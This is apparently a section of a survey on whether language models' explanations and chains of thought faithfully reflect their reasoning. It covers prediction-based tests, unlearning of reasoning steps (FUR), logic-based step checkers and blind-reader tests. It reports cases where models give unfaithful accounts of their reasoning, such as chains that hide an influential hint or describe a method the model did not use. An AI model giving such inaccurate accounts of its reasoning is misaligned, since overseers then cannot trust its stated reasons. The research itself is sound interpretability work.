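With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, such as 2 to 9. With the two inputs renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The original names, "max" and "min", had apparently led it to describe what such a function ought to do.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases for two Qwen models with 8 and 397 billion parameters and asked each model why it had behaved as it did. Five predictors, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The predictors did no better with the models' explanations than with the conversation alone.

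Karvonen and colleagues suggest that different tasks may explain why their result differs from Mayne and colleagues', and this seems likely. A description of a heart patient lists about a dozen features, and an explanation can help just by indicating which ones the model weighted most. In the coding example, the model would have to notice that two variable names in a 50-line script had misled it. The researchers also chose unexpected behaviour, which makes their sample harder than everyday use, although this is the behaviour people most often want a model to explain.

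### What the predictor already knows

A second objection is that a predictor may ignore the explanation and rely on its own knowledge. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, raise this objection about human predictors and argue that researchers should therefore measure faithfulness separately. Chen and colleagues had tried to address it by telling people to follow the explanation wherever it applies and fill the gaps with ordinary human knowledge. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should expect it to answer "yes" about pigs, because pigs are omnivores. But if the model lacks the information that pigs are omnivores and answers "no", it loses precision even though it has followed its explanation.

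In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that model predictors often rely on what they already know. The predictors guessed the outputs of small text classifiers, such as one that reads a biography and names the person's profession. The classifier had been wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the possible labels scored above 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions, although it helped more when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

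One remedy is to replace the labels with codes such as "Class_1", so that the predictor can't solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues found that the highest-scoring explanations then merely revealed which profession each code stood for. None of the explanations in this study were self-explanations (a separate small language model wrote the free-text ones), so the results are better evidence about the test than about what models can explain about themselves.

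Mayne and colleagues' design handles part of this objection. The predictor's existing knowledge raises its accuracy both with and without the explanation, so it can't produce a gain by itself. Knowing the correct answers would also have helped the predictor little, because the models it was predicting were often wrong. On the six datasets with correct answers, GPT-5.2 averaged about 67% accuracy and Gemma 3 27B about 50%.

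The predictor's ability still affects the score. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Strong predictors have less room to improve, but that explains only some of the difference. Normalizing for it by applying the NSG formula to each predictor's average accuracy still gives 23% to 24% for the two strongest and 33% to 36% for the others. Mayne and colleagues did not use the best models then available as predictors, and those might have gained even less.

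The explanations also made predictors less likely to expect a change when the model's answer stayed the same between the two questions. Predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit, and in practice it is one. But almost any sensible discussion of the first patient might remind a predictor that the second is very similar, whether or not it described how the model had decided.

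To test this possibility, they showed the predictor an explanation from another family's model that had given the same answer, instead of the model's own explanation. The figures below are NSG averages for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
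| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case where swapping the explanations mattered, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee with a bachelor's degree and a low salary would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, whereas Claude stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other's.

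Mayne and colleagues emphasize that a model's own explanation consistently helps predictors more than another model's does. The second column of figures seems at least as important, because it shows that another model's explanation still delivers roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what predictors learn is therefore how a capable model would reason about such a case, rather than anything specific to the model that answered.

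In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a larger difference with reading-comprehension questions. Llama 3 8B's chains of thought raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. The chains may have helped partly by giving away answers. For example, one chain included the observation that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, which settles a follow-up question about when that office was founded.

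### Privileged self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour. A model might instead explain itself better because it can draw on its chain of thought, which other models never see. The Gemma 3 models don't write a separate chain of thought and still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five and fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included all the Gemma models.

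Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, but this advantage could also come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a reply by Song and colleagues, who argue that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that every model resembles itself most. Lindsey accepts that models have privileged access to their own learned concepts, but does not think these results show that they are aware of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how a model could also succeed without observing anything internal, by working out the response it would give and using that to answer.

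The swapping experiment can't distinguish self-knowledge from similarity between models, because all the substitute explanations came from other model families. A closely related model might have explained GPT-5.2's decisions as well as GPT-5.2 did.

More direct tests have mostly found no privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), researchers had models write a sentence and then judge their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. Other models judged it from the prompt and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the models were no more accurate about themselves than the other models were. If the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they tended to report a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

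Karvonen and colleagues trained two models of similar size, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on the same set of about 24,000 examples to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. Qwen did no better than Llama, and Llama had no advantage either when the task was to predict its own behaviour. Li and colleagues had earlier found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models, but in the simpler setting of planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may take more training data to appear when behaviour is more varied. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed.

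An explanation can help predict a model's answers whatever its source, so the case for testing explanations by prediction doesn't depend on the model having privileged access to its own reasoning. But if another model could have written most of the explanation, accurate predictions are weak evidence that the first model is reporting its own reasoning, and they don't show that the stated reasons caused its answer.

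## The case for free-text explanations tested by unlearning

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a reason it gives by removing the reason and checking whether the answer changes. Deleting a sentence from the chain of thought may not remove the reason, because the same information may also be stored in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For example, if a model writes that refracting light means bending it, the model can still use the definition stored in its weights after someone deletes that sentence.

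In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) conclude that testing a rationale's faithfulness requires changing the model's weights. A rationale has *contextual faithfulness* if the answer depends on its text, which researchers test by editing the text or the question. It has *parametric faithfulness* if it matches information in the weights (or parameters) that the model uses. To test for parametric faithfulness, Tutek and colleagues use *unlearning* to make the information in one sentence of the rationale less available to the model, then ask the question again. Their method, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), works with rationales in ordinary language and doesn't require translating the question into a program.

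### Inserting a mistake into the text

Tutek and colleagues compare FUR with a test of contextual faithfulness from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. In that test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of a model's chain of thought to include a mistake. They deleted everything after the mistake, had the first model continue from there, and asked it for an answer.

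In one example, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in the model's reasoning chain to 20%. The model calculated 6%, found that this was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67% from the list. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model had followed the altered chain rather than the question.

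Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The answer changed about half the time on algebra problems but only 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the places where the mistake could fall. The model got 96% of those science questions right without any chain of thought, so it rarely needed one.

Tutek and colleagues think that both outcomes are ambiguous. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its stated reasoning, or it may have recovered the correct information from its weights and reasoned as the chain described. If the answer changes, the mistake itself may have misled the model, since language models are very sensitive to their prompts. The television example shows that the model reads its chain, but not that the original chain described how it would otherwise have reached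 7.2%. Tutek and colleagues accept that these effects won't decide every case, but they object that a test that only edits text cannot rule them out.

### Unlearning one sentence at a time

In FUR, Tutek and colleagues prompt the model twice on each question, once for an immediate answer and once for a chain of thought followed by an answer. They keep only the questions on which the two answers agree. They then split the chain into sentences and skip any with fewer than two content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers).

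*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which object best illustrates the refraction of light, with eyeglasses, mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets as the options. The model chooses eyeglasses. Its chain of thought has three steps: a definition of refracting as bending light, the question of which object bends light, and the statement that eyeglasses are a great example.

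To make the model unlearn the first step, Tutek and colleagues train it not to predict the step's content words. For instance, the training lowers the probability of "light" after "Refract means to bend". They leave out minor words such as "to" because unlearning those had made the model less fluent.

The obvious way to do this is to run ordinary training backwards, so that it increases the model's error on the chosen words. But the error has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this kind of training keeps pushing hard after the model has stopped predicting the words, and soon reduces its output to gibberish. The method they propose instead, which FUR uses, minimizes this quantity:

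L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original model gives to a word, p_new is the probability that the model gives to it during unlearning, and β is a setting that the researchers choose. The loss falls as p_new falls but can't go below zero. The push on each word also weakens as unlearning proceeds. Compared with backwards training, its strength is

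W = 2 × p_new^β / (p_new^β + p_old^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal and W is 1. As p_new approaches zero, so does W. With the β of 0.1 that Tutek and colleagues use, W is still 0.77 when a word has become a hundred times less likely, which is a gentle brake. FUR therefore also relies on brief training, with only five passes over each sentence, and on a second term that protects the rest of what the model knows:

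L = L_NPO + KL(new ‖ old)

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(w) × log(p_new(w) / p_old(w))

The sum runs over every possible next word w. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original's, and is zero if they are identical. Tutek and colleagues calculate it on four sentences from the chains for other questions, so the training penalizes the model for changing its predictions there.

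They update only the second matrix in each layer's feed-forward block, because earlier research had found that it acts as a store of memories. They start again from the original model for each sentence, so a chain of eight sentences produces eight altered models.

Two checks on each altered model come next. *Efficacy* is the proportional drop in the probability of the unlearned sentence:

efficacy = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

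For example, if the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.30, efficacy is 40%. Tutek and colleagues don't aim for 100%, because a model that could never produce the sentence would probably write badly in general. *Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the model still answers as it did before. In the main experiments, average efficacy ranged from 11% to 72% and average specificity from 95% to just over 99%. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 0.3 points. Efficacy is measured on one exact wording, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the underlying fact.

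Finally, the researchers ask the altered model for a direct answer. They don't show it the old chain of thought, because that text could supply the information that unlearning removed.

### Hard and soft scores

The *hard* score for a chain is 1 if unlearning any of its steps changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Each step also gets a *soft* score, which is the drop in the probability of the first answer:

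soft score = p(first answer, original model) − p(first answer, altered model)

Suppose the original model gives "eyeglasses" a probability of 0.80, and the model that has unlearned the definition of "refract" gives it 0.35. The soft score for that step is 0.45. The new model's answer depends on how the remaining 0.65 is divided among the other options. If "mirrors" has 0.40, the model answers "mirrors" and the hard score is 1. If the other three options have 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the model still answers "eyeglasses" and the hard score is 0, unless unlearning another step changes the answer. A soft score is negative when unlearning the step raises the probability of the original answer.

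A chain needs only one faithful step to get a hard score of 1, because Tutek and colleagues think that a single faithful step shows that the chain captures the gist of the model's reasoning. This favors long chains, which have more chances to pass, and a score of 1 doesn't show whether the other steps are faithful.

### How often the answers changed

The main experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and five multiple-choice datasets. Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning with inserted mistakes on four of the datasets, each with about 230 questions: ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science), Sports, and StrategyQA (general knowledge). The first figure in each cell of the table is the percentage of questions on which unlearning at least one step changed the answer, and the second is the percentage on which inserting a mistake into at least one step changed it.

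| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed answers on 22% to 71% of questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it changed more answers than inserting mistakes did. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that tests of contextual faithfulness may underestimate how faithful chains of thought are.

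The comparison is not quite fair to the older test, though. Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, whereas Tutek and colleagues replaced one sentence and kept the rest of the chain. In their example, the question is whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the altered sentence describes him as a talented mathematician. The sentences after it still say that his lyrics are about storytelling rather than mathematics, and that rhyming about numbers is not the same as solving hard problems. A model that reads this chain carefully should still answer "no".

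When unlearning changes the answer, Tutek and colleagues count this as good evidence that the model was using the information in the step. The specificity check suggests that most other answers stayed the same, so general damage is a less likely explanation. An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret, and they give three possible causes: the unlearning may have failed to remove the information, the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that the changes they see come from losing the targeted information.

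Phi-3's results on StrategyQA may be an example of the first cause. Unlearning changed only 22% of its answers, and average efficacy was 19%, both the lowest among the 16 combinations of model and dataset in the table. The model had probably kept much of what the researchers were trying to remove.

Answers changed more often when the unlearning was stronger. Tutek and colleagues varied the size of the training steps and found a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and the share of answers that changed. They read this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful and that better unlearning would reveal more of this faithfulness. But stronger unlearning also does more damage to the model's answers to other questions. When they raised the efficacy for Llama 8B on StrategyQA from 39% to 77%, the share of changed answers rose from 33% to 90%, but specificity fell from 95% to 67%, meaning that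 the model also changed a third of its answers to other questions. The correlation would therefore probably be high even if many of the reasoning steps had played no part in the answer.

### Unlearning an irrelevant sentence

Even at the milder settings in the main experiments, side effects could raise the hard score more than the specificity suggests. A specificity of 98% means that unlearning one step changes the answers to 2% of other questions. But the hard score counts a change after any step, and most chains have six to nine steps. If every chain had eight steps and the side effects of each step were independent, side effects alone would give about 15% of questions a hard score of 1 (1 − 0.98^8).

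Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured these side effects directly. They repeated the FUR experiments with the Llama models, then ran them again with a replacement for each step. In one version, the replacement was an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another chain. In the other, it was the original sentence with its words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the meaning. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the answers changed this often:

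| Dataset | Original step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1% | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Sports | 26.9% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| StrategyQA | 34.4% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| Average | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |

In the refraction example, the model changed its answer after unlearning the step about eyeglasses, which seems reasonable. But it also did so after unlearning an irrelevant sentence about how long something takes to decompose. Unlearning the irrelevant sentences had not accidentally removed the original steps, since it lowered the probability of those steps only about a tenth as much as unlearning the steps themselves did.

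This is a serious problem for the claim that the hard score is a lower bound. An irrelevant sentence produced about 60% as many changes as the real step, so an average of only 14 percentage points depends on the step's content. That remaining effect is still useful, and it was 18 to 19 points on the two science datasets. Mitsuhashi and colleagues caution that subtraction may not isolate it exactly, because some sentences disturb the weights more than others. The gap between the real steps and the shuffled sentences is even smaller, at 12 points, although a model might partly recover a sentence's meaning from its shuffled words.

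The step about eyeglasses names the answer, so unlearning it trains the model directly against saying "eyeglasses" in the context of that question. The model might then change its answer without having lost any reason for it. A change after unlearning the definition of "refract" would be better evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Tutek and colleagues also examined the new chains of thought that the altered models generated. They selected cases in which the direct answer and the answer after a chain of thought had both changed to the same new option. GPT-4o classified 67% to 94% of the pairs of old and new chains as supporting different answers. Tutek and colleagues conclude that unlearning affects the reasoning as well as the final choice. The high figures are not surprising, though, because the new chain led to a new answer in every selected case. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found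 that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled sentences also changed the chains considerably.

### Influential steps and convincing steps

The soft score could help someone find which of eight steps mattered most. To see whether people would pick the same ones, Tutek and colleagues asked 15 graduate students to rate from 1 to 5 how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Across 100 steps, the correlation between these ratings and the soft scores was only 0.15. Excluding the steps whose removal had made the model more confident raised it to 0.27.

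Tutek and colleagues see the low correlation as more evidence that faithfulness and plausibility differ. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. But a lot of noise in the soft scores would also lower the correlation, and the experiments with irrelevant sentences suggest that the scores are noisy. The ratings may be noisy too, since only one person rated each step. The study gives stronger evidence that readers can't replace the test than that the test finds the right steps.

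### Questions on which the reasoning changed the answer

The most important limit of FUR is that it covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Tutek and colleagues test the altered models by asking for direct answers, and they argue that they can assume the model reasons the same way in both cases only when the answers match. This is a reasonable precaution, although different lines of reasoning can still lead to the same answer.

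The unlearning test excludes every question on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which is where the text most clearly had an effect. On Sports, for example, Phi-3 got 61% of the questions right when it answered directly and 79% when it reasoned first, so at least 18% of its answers must have changed. Questions that a model can answer only by working through the steps will rarely qualify. Tutek and colleagues also avoided arithmetic, because facts are easier to unlearn than calculation. The results therefore mostly concern questions that a model can answer from memory, with a chain of thought that states what it remembers.

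A chain can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They examined cases where a model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. For Llama 3B, at least half of the chains they could test with FUR contained a step whose removal changed the answer. They argue that such a chain may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The figure is probably too high, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that side effects account for much of that model's score. FUR also can't detect the hint itself, because it covers only knowledge that the chain states, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

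### Larger models and reasoning models

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The difference between unlearning a real step and unlearning an irrelevant or shuffled one was much smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, so removing one piece of information has less effect. If so, FUR will become less informative as models grow, because answers will often stay unchanged even when a chain is faithful. But they did not tune the size of the training steps for the larger model, so this comparison is less reliable than their other results.

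Neither follow-up applied FUR to a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write long chains of thought before it answers. Zaman and Srivastava studied one, Qwen3-32B, but with other tests, such as replacing the chain with an ellipsis. One obstacle is computing time, because every step needs its own altered model. A dataset of about 230 questions took Tutek and colleagues 16 to 20 hours even with small models and short chains, and a reasoning model's chains would be longer. Unlike the prediction tests, FUR also requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't run it on most commercial models. On hard problems, a reasoning model's direct answers would probably also match its reasoned ones less often, leaving fewer questions to test.

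## The case for checking or training free-text reasoning

Prediction and unlearning tests can measure how faithful a free-text rationale is, but they don't make it more faithful. A solver does, because it derives the answer from the text. Several groups have tried to get some of the same assurance from reasoning written in ordinary language. Some check each written step with a logic program. Others pass the steps to a reader that has not seen the question, or train the model so that its answer depends more on what it wrote.

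### Checking each step with a logic program

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker that works through a chain of thought one step at a time. One of their examples asks whether a boy named Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain has four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, his parent.
2. In 2023 he is at most 18 years old.
3. Children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify.
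4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

A language model translates each step into first-order logic. Step 2, for instance, becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The solver Z3 then tests whether this follows from the statements VeriCoT has already accepted. It searches for a case where all of those statements are true and the new one is false, and the step follows only if no such case exists. After step 1, no accepted statement connects a birth year to an age, so Charlie could be 40, and step 2 does not yet follow.

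VeriCoT then has a language model draw missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. Here the model generates the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and step 2 then follows. Step 3 follows from a broader rule in the source document that covers everyone under 21 who lives with a parent. Step 4 follows without a new premise.

A step that fails gets one of three labels. *Contradiction* means it conflicts with an accepted statement, *ungrounded* means VeriCoT found no acceptable premises to support it, and *untranslatable* means the language model could not express it in logic. Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had put Charlie at 15 or younger, VeriCoT would report an inconsistency. But with the premise they give, the right label would be "ungrounded", because someone who is at most 18 could be 15, so the claim has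 no support but doesn't conflict with anything.

The VeriCoT paper reports tests of the method on logic puzzles from ProofWriter, tax-law questions from the SARA dataset, and biomedical questions from BioASQ. A reasoning chain passes only if every step passes. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among chains that passed | Correct answers among chains that failed |
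|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |

Feng and colleagues' description of a pass as a strong predictor of a correct answer fits the logic puzzles but not the biomedical questions, where chains that passed were only about 4 percentage points more likely to have a correct answer than chains that failed. Most chains about law and medicine failed, and most of the failed chains still had correct answers.

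Nearly all the passes depended on the added premises. When the researchers turned off the search for premises, pass rates fell to between 0.6% and 3.3%. This is a weakness, because a language model chooses the premises after seeing the step they have to support, and Z3 does not check whether the premises are true. Feng and colleagues therefore have another language model judge them. It judged 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 77% to 81% necessary. They acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the translated chain follows from the premises, and that the translation or the premises may be wrong. But the premises are written out, so a reader who thinks one is false can see what depends on it.

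Feng and colleagues also showed the model the errors in its failed chains and had it revise them. The revisions apparently improved the arguments much more than the answers. Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction. On ProofWriter, the share of passing chains with a correct answer fell from 94% to 90%.

### Checking while the model writes

By the time VeriCoT finds a mistake, the model may have built several more steps on it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, therefore check each step before the model writes the next one. They score it as follows:

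step score = λ × premises + (1 − λ) × inference

The premises part is 1 if the step relies only on the given information and acceptable common sense, and 0 otherwise. The inference part is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation won't run, and in between if the solver can't decide. λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. If the score or the running average is too low, the model gets a short description of what is wrong and rewrites the chain from that step.

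On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, LogicTrack reduced the share of unverified steps for all seven models, with the largest drop for Gemini 2.5, from 76% to 28%. Accuracy rose for four models, stayed the same for one, and fell for Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. On e-SNLI, which asks how two sentences are related, 89% of Llama's steps passed with LogicTrack, but only 22% of its answers were right. The solver checks the steps, but the model still supplies the final answer, and a chain of valid steps can end before it answers the question or reach a conclusion that the model then does not use.

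*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A model working on a puzzle about three people's jobs correctly concludes that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its answer. The paper's checker has the model make one small claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. The checker keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that conflicts with the grid, and fills in whatever the accepted claims imply, which makes it partly a solver. But it tests only for consistency, so if the clues leave open whether Alice has the cat or the fish, the model can guess "cat" and the checker will accept it.

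Claude Haiku solved none of 14 puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought, 12 with SymStep, and all 14 when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next. Those suggestions seem to matter more than the checking. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 100% with suggestions alone and 72% with checking alone. The zero for chain of thought is a little suspicious, since the same model solved two of the four easiest puzzles when it answered directly. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty answer-reading program affected a larger model's baseline scores.

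A sound reasoning step can also fail a check because it was translated badly. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors by translating every step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the translations disagree, or if the failure disappears after a small rewording, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it attributes the failure to the reasoning and, where possible, gives a counterexample. This should catch many accidental errors, though both translations could still get an ambiguous sentence wrong in the same way.

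### Valid steps that the model did not use

Cui and colleagues call a chain "faithful" if all its steps pass. In the sense used here, that makes it *valid*, which is a different property. The earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 shows the difference. The model said it had used the schoolbook method, which comes to three steps:

1. 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
2. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9 in the tens column.
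3. The sum is 95.

A step checker would pass all three steps. The argument has no errors, but as far as Anthropic's researchers could tell, the model did not use it.

A better checker would not solve this problem, because a checker reads only the rationale C, and whether the model used C depends on what it would have answered if C had been different. If one model adds the numbers by the schoolbook method, and another recalls the sum from memory and then writes out the same three steps, a checker must give both rationales the same result. A failed check is also weak evidence that a rationale is unfaithful. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a model followed the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to a wrong answer, so it had used the false step.

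A valid argument is enough for some purposes. An official deciding Charlie's case needs a sound argument that he qualifies, and if the translation and premises are right, it doesn't matter how the model found that argument. The same is true of a mathematical proof. But a valid argument for one decision doesn't show how the model will treat the next applicant, or whether it treated Charlie differently because of his name. For those questions, it matters how the model reached its decision.

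### Handing the steps to a blind reader

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) treats an explanation as a set of instructions and tests whether a blind reader, which receives the instructions but not the question, can carry them out. The instructions list operations without giving intermediate numbers or the final answer. The reader combines GPT-4o-mini, which interprets the steps, with ordinary programs that do the arithmetic and match rules.

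In the lego problem, for example, suitable instructions would be to multiply 8 by 20 and add 5, divide the result by 15, and subtract the quotient from 13. A reader who knows nothing about John or his toys can follow them and get 2.

Yang tested 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations in response to four kinds of prompt, including a request for an ordinary chain of thought. The figures show how many of the model's correct answers the blind reader also reached.

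| Benchmark | Average of four prompts | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a function's output) | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 85.8% | 95.9% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 68.2% | 95.8% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several sources) | 38.5% | 42.2% |

Yang interprets the averages as a ranking of subjects, with mathematics and code at the top, knowledge-heavy questions in the middle and HotpotQA at the bottom. The second column suggests that the middle group ranks where it does mostly because of the prompts. With an ordinary chain of thought, five of the six benchmarks have similar scores. On BBH, a prompt that asks for a plan first lowered the score to 45.7%.

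HotpotQA scores are low with every prompt. Yang says this is because the questions need outside facts that reasoning steps can't contain. The test's rules may also contribute. "Find the film's director, then find where she was born" is a complete procedure, but a reader who can't look anything up can't use it to get the answer.

High scores are good evidence of sufficiency, since the blind reader sees only C, but weaker evidence that the stated operations produced the answer. If the steps repeat enough of the question, a language model can solve the problem its own way. Lyu gives a similar warning about neural networks that predict answers from rationales. Yang uses the ordinary programs to limit this problem.

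The test doesn't show whether the original model needed the steps to reach its answer, since it answered before the blind reader saw them. The schoolbook instructions for 36 + 59 would also pass. Yang also compares the reader's result with the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a wrong answer that follows faithfully from a wrong explanation counts as a failure. The opposite case was rare, but two of GPT-4o-mini's 14 wrong answers on GSM8K with an ordinary chain of thought came with steps from which the blind reader got the right answer. In those two cases, as in the original lego example, the model's answer didn't follow from its own steps.

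### Training the answer to depend on the text

A checker or a blind reader leaves the model unchanged. Jia and colleagues instead train models to rely more on their chains of thought, and measure progress against their three requirements that a chain be sufficient, complete and necessary.

The measure of sufficiency is the entropy of the probabilities that a separate model gives to the possible answers after reading only the chain. Lower entropy means a more sufficient chain. With two possible answers, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 98% to 2% has an entropy of about 0.14 bits.

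For the other two requirements, Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to each word (strictly, each token) in front of it. They call this g_t. It is the size of the gradient, or roughly how much the model's error on its answer would change if the internal representation of word t shifted slightly. They then work out what share of the total sensitivity belongs to the question and what share to the chain:

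Grad-DE = Σ g_t over the question / Σ g_t over question, chain and answer

Grad-Nec = Σ g_t over the chain / Σ g_t over question, chain and answer

If the question accounts for 3 units of sensitivity, the chain for 6 and the answer's own words for 1, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A low Grad-DE suggests that the model makes little use of the direct path from question to answer, and a high Grad-Nec suggests that it relies on the chain. Both scores are approximations because the gradient describes tiny changes rather than the effect of replacing a step. The formulas also add up sensitivity over words, so a longer chain may score higher partly because of its length.

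To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which hides the chain from the model and records how far its answer probabilities move, ranked them in the wrong order. With only two models, a measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

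The training itself is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Jia and colleagues leave the writing and scoring alone and change only the update, in four alternative ways:

- *Update mask* hides the question from the answer while calculating the update.
- *Gradient mask* lets the answer use the question as usual, but stops the update from strengthening that connection.
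- *CoT Gradient* allows only the words in the chain to contribute directly to the change in weights.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the question and trains it to cope with the disturbance.

After training, the model still has access to the question when it answers, so it can still go directly from question to answer without relying on its reasoning. The training only discourages it from doing so.

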